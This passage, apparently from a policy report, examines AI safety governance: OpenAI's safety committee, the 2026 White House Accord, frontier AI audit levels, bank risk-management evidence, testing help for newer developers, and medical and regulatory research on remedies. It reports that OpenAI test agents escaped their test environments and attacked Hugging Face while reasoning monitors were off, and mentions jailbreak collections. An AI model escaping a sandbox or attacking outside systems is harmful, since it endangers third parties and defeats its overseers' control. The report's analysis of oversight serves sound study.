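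The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit registered in Delaware with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. They agreed not to object in return for conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

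- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over what the company does on safety and security.
- The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
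- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The mission-only rule is unusually strong. In the condition for adoption, directors must set w to 1, because harm to the public counts in full, and ignore R, at least where R means lost profit. A director could still count R by arguing that the mission suffers if a less careful rival gets ahead. Some people at frontier developers sincerely believe this, so the rule may change fewer decisions than its wording suggests.

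Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring and has no obvious reason to favor the committee. It is the best evidence that the committee has real power, though the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why.

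OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. We would hope to see this if safety staff had influence. But the decision came after a public scandal, and it is unclear whether the committee or the executives made it.

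The Hugging Face attack is less encouraging. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

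It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. The committee could have intervened, because its remit covers development as well as release. A check just before launch would have been too late, since the harm came from a model still under test. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign group found no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Until the nonprofit has such staff, the committee will learn mostly what executives choose to tell it.

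### Who can stop a release under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for each layer, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

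| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use; keep them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
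| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord therefore includes internal audit, outside audit and a reporting line to the board, but as Mascellino describes its four layers, none can delay or stop a release. An auditor who finds a broken control reports it to the board committee, and the company can launch the model in the meantime. The committee has to make sure that problems get fixed. A determined group of directors could treat that duty as grounds for holding a model back, but directors could already do so through their power over the chief executive. The government gains no power to block a release. Under the Accord, executives still decide whether to release a model, unless their board is willing to confront them. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but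 it had that power before the Accord. The nonprofit's board set out that authority in September 2024, and the two states' conditions preserved it.

The promises are also voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor in December, release several models in the spring and receive its first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline.

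Even so, the Accord could help a safety team. A team that reports to directors is harder to ignore than one that emails executives, and directors who have received a written warning can't later say they didn't know. It would help much more if the companies agreed not to launch a model until the board committee has read the auditor's findings and approved the launch.

### How much an auditor should see

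The value of the Accord's outside audits will depend on what the companies let auditors examine. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had proposed a much more demanding audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally.

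The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The level is higher when the auditor has more access and relies less on what the company tells it.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
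- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a broader view of risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and pilot projects to make them so.

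Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might inspect a model's internals, its training process, governance records and how compute is allocated, and interview staff. Some of these checks bear directly on a safety team's power. An auditor with the compute records could have found out within days what share the Superalignment team was getting, and one who interviewed staff in the spring of 2026 might have heard about the missing monitoring. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model can make an audit out of date within weeks.

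Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, so the amount of auditing they recommend deserves scrutiny. However, their proposed safeguards would mostly make auditors' work harder.

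The Accord does not specify an assurance level. The first audits will probably resemble AAL-1 at best, because there is less than a month between the agreement on dates and the deadline for hiring.

### What happened at the banks

Banks have had both powerful and powerless risk managers for long enough that researchers can compare them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index took into account whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

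Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating performance and better stock returns during it, in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

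The index mostly measures rank, so a company could appoint a chief risk officer and still score poorly if the officer was junior and badly paid. For AI developers, this suggests that forming a safety team by 31 December will matter less than whether the team's head has the standing to argue with the head of product.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the risk officer's rank from the effect of the bank's own caution. A cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and lend carefully. If so, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might change little. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for fixed differences between banks, which makes this explanation less likely, but a bank's attitude to risk can change, for instance under a new chief executive. The index also doesn't record whether a risk officer ever blocked a deal.

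The result is hard to transfer from banking to AI. A bank's bad loans hurt the bank itself, so a strong risk officer protects its shareholders, at least over a few years. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, so shareholders have less reason to tolerate someone who prevents it. Banks also have regulators who can punish weak risk management. The study is good evidence that the standing of risk staff is related to how much risk a company takes, but weaker evidence that an AI developer would leave such staff in place when they became expensive.

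### Rules that owners can undo

The main objection to governance reform is that whoever controls a company can change its internal rules, and is most likely to do so when those rules start to matter. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and later removed it. Formal authority can also fail without any change in the rules. In 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman, but the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several directors who had voted to fire him left the board. That dispute was about the chief executive, not a particular safety measure, but a safety committee that halted a very profitable release could face the same pressure.

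Law can put some rules beyond the owners' reach, as OpenAI's 2025 conditions show. The memorandum with California ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI's executives can't simply cancel the committee's power in a bad quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes about the memorandum. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

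The details are less reassuring. The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the state's approval. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may give up. Nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. The conditions require that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named one.

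The two states could impose conditions because OpenAI was a charity that wanted something from them. They have no such leverage over a developer that was never a charity, so giving safety staff similar protection across the industry would take a statute. It would have to specify the power itself, such as an independent committee's right to halt a release. SB 53 instead penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with that law and with the European Code of Practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker than the company's older voluntary one and omits the provision that makes the internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

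## What helps a newer developer that lacks the skill or staff?

A newer developer may employ nobody who knows how to monitor its tests, whereas OpenAI had such people and its executives chose not to wait for them. Without such staff, K is 0 in the condition for adoption, and the measure goes unused even if everyone at the company wants it.

Some newer developers are now close behind the leaders. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from benchmark scores in early December, that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started in 2023. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If those gaps hold, an ability that first alarms a frontier developer in January could appear in an open model between April and August.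 Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### A biological test from start to finish

A new developer may want to test whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how leading developers run such tests. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

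1. Biologists and security experts work out how an attack might unfold and which steps defeat most people who try. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, the test has to measure whether the model makes up for a lack of it.
2. The testers choose or write questions and tasks that match those steps.
3. Engineers prepare a version of the model that rarely refuses, then use prompting, software tools and further training to get its best performance. Otherwise a model that won't answer looks like one that doesn't know.
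4. The testers run everything several times, look for bugs, and compare the results with those of human experts or an earlier model.
5. Somebody with authority, usually outside the testing team, compares the results with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop.

The amount of work depends on the kind of test. Comparing the model's benchmark scores with an older model's takes days, because it is mostly automated. Checking whether the model can get a novice past a particular obstacle takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices carry out a harmless stand-in for the attack, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum warns that these tests may not be feasible for every model.

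Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, including time for design and debugging. They expect testers to have qualifications such as a doctorate, experience developing a recognised test, or three years' work in the field.

A developer well behind the frontier can often stop after the cheapest test, because a model that scores below one already known to be acceptably safe probably adds little danger. But a first-time developer has no earlier model of its own to compare with, so it must use another developer's. The Code requires it to know a good deal about that model's design and safeguards, which rules out most rivals' closed models, but a well-documented open model might serve. As newcomers catch up, fewer models known to be acceptably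 safe score higher than theirs, so more newcomers need the expensive tests.

| Part of the test | Who else can supply it | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Contractors, specialist testing organisations, government institutes | Find them early and explain the model to them |
| Questions, tasks and software | Free public collections | Adapt them to its own model |
| A version that rarely refuses | Nobody | Train it and keep it from thieves |
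| Computing power | An institute that runs the test itself | Pay for the rest |
| Threshold | Other developers' published frameworks | Justify it for its own model |
| Decision | Nobody | Name somebody who can say no |

Outsiders can therefore supply most of the skill, provided the developer gives them the model and acts on what they find.

### Free tools

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, a software library for testing models. OECD's *Inspect* describes it as free, open source and intended for start-ups as well as governments. UK AISI points to a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own testing software because Inspect already had features that Apollo would have needed months to develop. These included secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments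 where an AI agent can act without reaching anything real. Other government institutions have also adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools.

A newcomer needs good sandboxes because testing a model's hacking skills is dangerous. OpenAI has far more security staff than a start-up, yet its agents escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026 even the experts at UK AISI reported that they still had work to do, in an update on how they had tightened the security of their own tests.

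Apollo's switch is good evidence that shared tools save experts time, but Apollo already knew how to test. A start-up that installs Inspect still needs someone who can tell whether a low score comes from a lack of knowledge, a refusal or a bug. UK AISI's newer tool, Transect, helps with part of this by letting evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

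Filtering tools are less standardised, which makes safety more expensive, according to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites this finding in its proceedings of the Columbia Convening, where Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers and practitioners in November 2024 to discuss what people who build on open models need. The finding is a report of developers' difficulties rather than a measurement.

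For a small team, this confusion is a capacity problem as well as a safety tax, because someone has to know the field well enough to choose a filter. Publishing another filter could make the choice harder. Agreeing on a standard would help more, as would mapping what the existing filters do, which the convening began to do. The participants also found that tests were scarce for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, so a developer working in those areas may find few tests to use.

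### Guidance and warnings from other developers

Written guidance costs almost nothing to share. The Frontier Model Forum has published a series of technical reports, including one that covers filters and user monitoring that may also suit companies building on someone else's model (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). But the reports mostly describe large companies with separate teams to train a model, test it and decide on its release, which a firm of 20 people can't copy. The advice also goes out of date quickly. The Forum described its testing guide as a snapshot of practice in April 2025, and a benchmark becomes useless for comparison once every model scores near the top.

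Chinese developers can use a domestic framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It breaks each risk into the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers and deception. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment seven months later. A novice can learn more from a finished assessment than from a list of principles. But the laboratory was following its own guidance, so its reports don't show that any newcomer has used it.

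Developers are more guarded about sharing information on attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged details of security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, under an agreement announced in March 2025. This information would be very useful to a company building its first filter, but only members have taken part so far, so newcomers outside the Forum don't get it. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier companies. It has some reason to be cautious, because a list of working jailbreaks would also help attackers.

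Compulsory incident reports do not fill this gap, because they go to a regulator and other developers may never see them. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the EU's AI Office. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them serve different purposes, and that a mechanism that conflates them may do none of them well.

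### Testing by governments

A government institute can carry out most of a test itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this work. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes hand over versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do.

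Developers' use of this kind of help is better documented than their use of any other described here, but these five are among the richest companies in the industry and have their own testers, so their participation shows little about newcomers. Moonshot AI, for example, would be unlikely to give an American agency an unreleased model.

The European Union is paying for outside help with modelling risks and building tests, through a €9.08 million tender described in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SecureBio (2026), which works on biological threats, belongs to the consortium that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The tender is meant to help the AI Office monitor compliance, but the office could presumably use the same tests to help small firms. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on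 AI safety* suggests it may not have much time for that. A small firm may also hesitate to admit to its regulator that it doesn't know how to comply.

### Lighter duties in Europe

Another way to help developers short of skill or staff is to require less of them. The Code by Samwald and colleagues lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, give less detail in their reports to the AI Office. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and periodic board checks can replace an internal audit department. These firms can also ask the AI Office for help working with outside evaluators, which the office "may" provide but is not required to.

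These concessions reduce the paperwork and senior staff a firm needs but leave the testing almost unchanged. That makes sense, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A firm of any size that searches early for qualified outside testers and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Other exemptions in the Code depend on the model, and these may help a newcomer more. A developer need not meet the Code's security requirements if its model is less capable than some open model, since a thief could download the better one. The open model Kimi is only three months behind the frontier, so this exemption could excuse many newcomers from some of the most demanding work in the Code.

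The trade group ACT, The App Association, complained that a draft of the Code held small firms to much the same standards as large ones and gave them no concrete tools or templates. The final version's safety chapter still has more concessions than templates, although the transparency chapter includes a form to fill in.

It is hard to tell from the number of signatories whether a code helps small developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, many of them small, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. But that chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so most of the small signatories promised nothing difficult about safety. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that far more companies signed a different EU code, on marking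 AI-generated content. About half were small or new, and the European Commission takes this as a sign that the code makes compliance easier for companies of all sizes. It probably does, but the number may also be higher because companies that only use AI, such as Lufthansa, could sign, and because the legal duty to mark content was about to take effect.

### Helping a competitor

An established developer might fear that such help will speed up a rival, and for testing the fear has some basis. The prompting, tools and further training that engineers use to get a model's best performance on a test also improve products, so a newcomer that learns to test well also learns to build better models. It could also train its next model on the test questions. Sharing filters, thresholds and warnings about attacks carries much less of this risk.

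An outside institute can reduce the spillover by running the test itself and returning only the results. The newcomer then learns less about testing and will need help again with its next model, which is a problem if the institute is short of staff. A developer could also use the resources this help saves to develop models faster. But newcomers got where they are without much help on safety, and a slight acceleration seems less worrying than a model three months behind the frontier that nobody has tested properly.

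### Who takes free help

Help won't lead a developer to adopt a measure it doesn't want, because moving K from 0 to 1 makes no difference if the expected saving is still smaller than C + R. Offering free help also shows whether skill was the obstacle. A developer that only lacked the ability should accept the help and start using the measure. If a developer refuses, or accepts but changes nothing, it probably has another reason for not using the measure.

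Free help has to be practical for a small company to use. The company may turn down free software because nobody has a spare month to learn it, or a free test because a bad result could reach a regulator or a court. Its managers may never have heard of the offer. It would be unfair to call such a company unwilling before somebody has offered it staff time and some confidentiality, and penalising it before then might do little for safety.

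A developer can also accept help for reasons other than needing it. xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, later agreed to government testing and signed the EU's safety chapter. Its testing agreement with CAISI became public a day after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering compulsory reviews, so the company may have wanted goodwill more than help.

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for why six companies that promised a safety framework had not published one. Twelve others had published theirs, including the start-up Magic, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what their policies share. Meta signed the code on marking content but is not on the list of companies that signed the Code of Practice, though it can certainly afford the staff to comply.

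Stelling and colleagues have in effect offered those twelve companies free help. They scored every company on every criterion, and with each of the 780 scores they published their reasoning and a specific suggestion for improvement. A company that adopts the easier suggestions in its next framework may only have lacked guidance, while more guidance is unlikely to help a company that ignores them.

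## Has matching remedies to causes worked in other fields?

There are too few AI developers to run an experiment comparing remedies matched to their reasons for not using safety measures with a standard remedy. Doctors and nurses also leave recommended practices unused, and medical researchers, who have thousands of clinics to study, have run dozens of such experiments. Scholars of business regulation and treaties have debated matching remedies to causes for decades, with less data.

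### Tailored programmes in medicine

In a tailored programme, organisers first find out what keeps health professionals from following a guideline, then choose activities to address it. In *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice*, Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, gives the example of nurses in a busy clinic who find a guideline too long to use in a short appointment. A tailored programme might give them a short visual summary or an electronic prompt, while an untailored one might send them the whole guideline.

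*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (Baker, Camosso-Stefinovic and colleagues, 2015) covers 32 trials that randomly assigned whole clinics, hospitals or similar groups to a tailored programme or a comparison. The results of 15 could be pooled, giving an odds ratio of 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.93). If professionals would otherwise follow a guideline with 60 patients in 100, this ratio raises the odds from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 2.34, or about 70 patients in 100. From a starting point of 20 in 100, the same ratio gives 28.

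Results varied widely around this average. One programme multiplied reports of adverse drug reactions by about ten, but the effect had disappeared 13 months later. Another programme followed an unusually thorough study of the barriers. It made patients with sore throats only 3% less likely to receive antibiotics, and it made no difference for urinary infections.

McHugh, Riordan and colleagues (2026) updated the review under the same title. They included 79 trials and reached much the same conclusion, that tailoring probably improves practice slightly. The table gives the pooled odds ratios from both versions.

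| Tailored programme compared with | Baker and colleagues | McHugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An untailored programme | 1.79 (8 trials) | 1.49 (23 trials) |
| No programme | 1.36 (7 trials) | 1.34 (24 trials) |

Tailored programmes appear to beat untailored ones by more than they beat no programme at all. This is probably because the two rows come from different kinds of trial, and the differences are small enough for chance to explain. It is less likely that untailored programmes do harm. Baker and colleagues' figure for the comparison with no programme could itself be due to chance.

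A bigger problem is that these trials don't show whether matching remedies to barriers caused the improvement. The 2015 review pooled eight trials that compared a tailored programme with an untailored one, and in seven of them the comparison group received only written materials or guidelines. Tailored programmes usually combined several activities, such as visits from an educator, group training and feedback on performance, so they may have done better only because they involved more effort. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether tailoring beats other ways of choosing activities. A fairer test would put equal effort into both groups and match the remedy to the barrier in only one.

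Other results also give little support to careful diagnosis. An earlier version of the review found that a more rigorous study of the barriers did not predict a larger effect, though it also reported that rigour was hard to judge. In 12 of the 32 trials in the 2015 review, the researchers did not clearly explain why they expected their remedy to work on the barriers they had found. University College Cork's *International Collaboration Publishes Updated Cochrane Review on Tailored Interventions* (2026) says the best ways to identify barriers and match remedies to them are still uncertain.

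The trials also dealt mostly with barriers that education might remove. Of the 32 trials, 25 reported barriers in individual professionals, such as a lack of knowledge or motivation. Only eight reported problems with incentives and resources, and only two reported social, political or legal barriers. Medicine therefore offers some evidence about disbelief and lack of capacity, but almost none about race pressure.

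### Five careful programmes with little effect

Some of the same researchers designed a more systematic test, the Tailored Implementation for Chronic Diseases project (2011 to 2015). Teams in five countries each chose a focus: obesity in England, depression in older people in Norway, chronic lung disease in Poland, cardiovascular risk in the Netherlands, and patients with several chronic illnesses in Germany. Each team asked health professionals what got in the way of good care, held group interviews to collect possible remedies, and tested the resulting programme in a randomised trial. None of the five programmes improved its main outcome, which was how well professionals followed the recommendations (Jäger, Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2016, *Process evaluation of five tailored programs*).

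The diagnosis was plausible. Jäger and colleagues surveyed professionals in four of the countries afterwards, and at least two-thirds of them considered 29 of the 38 targeted barriers relevant. At least two-thirds of those who had received a programme also thought it had changed 36 of the 38. Yet on average only 47% said they had used any given activity. The mismatch was especially wide in the Netherlands, where nearly everyone reported that the barriers had changed, although the average activity had reached only 31% of respondents. Only 47 people from the programme groups answered, so the percentages are rough, but people seem to be poor judges of whether somebody has removed an obstacle to their work.

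Wensing (2017), in *The Tailored Implementation in Chronic Diseases (TICD) project*, offers ten hypotheses to explain the lack of effect. One that matters especially for AI is that the teams gave priority to barriers they thought they could change, so they left out others, such as how doctors are paid and how clinics are organised. Jäger and colleagues suspect that some of these apparently unchangeable barriers were decisive. After the English trial failed, Goodfellow, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention*, recommended exploring remedies for time pressure, financial disincentives and administrative constraints, perhaps with the help of managers and policymakers.

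The condition for adoption predicts this. A programme can remove several real barriers and change nothing if the binding constraint remains. An AI safety organisation could easily make the same mistake. It can write guidance and run workshops but can't change what a developer loses to its rivals, so it will be tempted to conclude that developers need guidance and workshops.

Other reasons Wensing lists concern willingness. Clinics that agreed to take part did not necessarily intend to change, and professionals seem to have picked the parts of the programme they liked. Wensing suggests that pressure from managers or strong financial incentives might have increased use, while somewhat reducing professional autonomy. Some of the remaining reasons count less against matching, such as that the follow-up may have been too short or that the comparison groups may have improved for unrelated reasons.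 Wensing concludes that tailoring makes intuitive sense but that there is not yet evidence to expect strong effects from it.

### Do experts agree on the match?

Matching also requires knowing which remedy fits which barrier. *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers* (Waltz, Powell and colleagues, 2019) examined whether specialists agree on this. The researchers invited 435 people who study or practise putting research findings to use in healthcare. Of these, 169 took part, and 85% of them considered themselves experts. The survey described 39 barriers in a sentence or two each and offered the same 73 remedies for all of them. For each barrier they accepted, participants ranked up to seven remedies they thought would best address it.

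The experts did not agree much. For each barrier, about 26 people responded, and together they chose an average of 47 different remedies. Perfect agreement would have produced six or seven, and if everyone had picked six at random, the expected number would have been about 65. The experts therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but they were far from a consensus. For 21 of the 39 barriers, at least half of the respondents chose the same remedy.

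Several of the barriers resemble the causes of non-adoption among AI developers, though none is an exact match.

| Cause at an AI developer | Nearest barrier in the survey | Remedies that at least half of respondents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | People see no need to change | 0 |
| Race pressure | Peers or competitors have not adopted the practice | 0 |
| Safety tax | The practice costs too much | 1 |
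| Safety team without authority | Leaders are not committed, involved or accountable | 0 |
| Lack of capacity | Staff lack usable information about the practice | 3 |

The experts agreed most where the problem made the remedy obvious, as when people lack information and presumably need to be given it. The remedy for uncommitted leaders is less obvious. Waltz and colleagues point out that their descriptions named each barrier without explaining how it arose, so each expert had to guess, for example, whether leaders doubted the evidence or had more urgent things to do. Several remedies might also work equally well, in which case the disagreement would matter less.

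The combined judgement of many experts may still be useful. Waltz and colleagues turned the answers into a tool that takes a list of barriers and returns the most popular remedies. *Comparing the CFIR-ERIC matching tool recommendations to real-world strategy effectiveness data* (Yakovchenko, Lamorte and colleagues, 2023) tested the tool on liver care in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The researchers identified barriers from group interviews with 197 staff and had the tool recommend 20 remedies. Fourteen of the 20, or 70%, were associated with better care, compared with 48% of the remedies in the wider comparison. This is encouraging, but it is a correlation, and well-run hospitals may both use sensible methods and look after their patients better.

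### Three kinds of rule-breaking firm

A wrong diagnosis may do more damage in regulation than in medicine. People offering a medical remedy usually want to help, but a regulator can also punish. Around 1980 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz interviewed American regulators and businesses and found three implicit theories of why firms break the law, each implying a different job for the regulator.

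| Kind of firm | Why it breaks a rule | Regulator's role | Nearest cause at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking the rule pays | Police officer, who deters with penalties | Safety tax or race pressure |
| Political citizen | It disagrees with the rule on principle | Politician, who negotiates and may adjust the rule | Disbelief |
| Incompetent organisation | It fails to organise itself to comply | Consultant, who educates | Lack of capacity |

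Kagan and Scholz argued that a regulator who relies on one theory of why firms break rules does harm whenever a firm has a different reason. Punishing a firm that sincerely objects to a rule can turn its disagreement into lasting resistance. Educating a firm that breaks rules for profit gives it more time to profit from the violation. They also thought that technical, bureaucratic and political constraints would make it hard for regulators to tailor their response to each violation. For example, an inspector who fines one company and advises another for the same offence will have trouble explaining the difference to the company that was fined.

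Their scheme has no separate category for companies whose safety teams lack authority. To an outsider, a company whose executives overrule its safety staff looks like a calculator, and a regulator would probably treat it as one.

The calculator also covers how a developer's choice depends on whether it expects its rivals to comply. The invented developer in the first section would be $30 million worse off if it adopted the measure, because it would lose business to rivals. To offset that loss with fines alone, a regulator with a one-in-four chance of catching the developer would have to fine it more than $120 million. But if the developer believes that its rivals will also comply, it will adopt the measure without being threatened with a fine. Penalties help against race pressure largely because they convince each company that the others will comply.

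Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, similarly reckoned that 20% of firms would comply whatever happened, 5% would try to cheat, and the other 75% would comply as long as they expected the cheats to be caught. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, doubts that these proportions hold in every industry and period, and expects more resistance where rules are especially costly to satisfy and violations are hard to detect. Both conditions apply to some AI safety measures. Protecting model weights from theft by states is very expensive, and outsiders may not learn for months how a developer uses a model that it keeps internal.

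### Persuasion first, then penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to regulate firms without diagnosing them first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992) they reject the choice between free markets and state control, and ask how government can work with the private regulation that already comes from industry associations, firms, peers and individual consciences. Their best-known idea is an enforcement pyramid, where the regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then criminal ones, and may finally take away the firm's licence.

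How a firm responds to persuasion helps show why it broke the rule. A firm that didn't know the rule should improve once somebody explains it, and one with a principled objection will argue, perhaps persuasively. A calculating firm will do nothing until it expects a penalty. Persuasion also costs less than prosecution and doesn't antagonise firms that would have cooperated.

The threat of severe penalties affects how firms respond to warnings. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by ignoring a rule. A warning letter costs it nothing, but if it expects a $50 million fine next year unless it changes, it does better to comply when the letter arrives. The regulator may therefore seldom need its harshest penalties, as long as firms believe it would use them.

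A calculator can exploit this patience by posing as an incompetent firm, thanking the regulator for its advice, promising to reform and then carrying on as before for another year. The regulator can learn from the firm's response only if it can check what the firm does next, so independent access is valuable here too. Britain adopted much of the pyramid into law after a government review in 2005, which shows that officials found it attractive but doesn't show that it raised compliance.

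For AI, escalating enforcement suits a late safety report better than the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because escalation takes several rounds and society must be able to survive the early violations. The US federal government also lacks most of the steps for escalating, including the power to block a dangerous model. Even with that power, a government anxious to stay ahead of China might hesitate to shut down one of its best developers. Developers would know this, so moderate penalties that the government would actually impose could influence them more than a drastic one.

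### Why countries break treaties

Countries that sign a treaty have no government above them to enforce it, much like developers under a voluntary agreement. In the 1990s, two groups of scholars disagreed about why some countries fail to comply.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that countries generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, since they could have refused to sign. They attributed most violations to ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to do what was promised, or the time needed to make changes. They recommended that treaty bodies clarify duties, make each country's conduct visible, settle disputes and offer technical help rather than rely on sanctions, which are costly and rarely used. In effect, they treated most violators as Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organisation.

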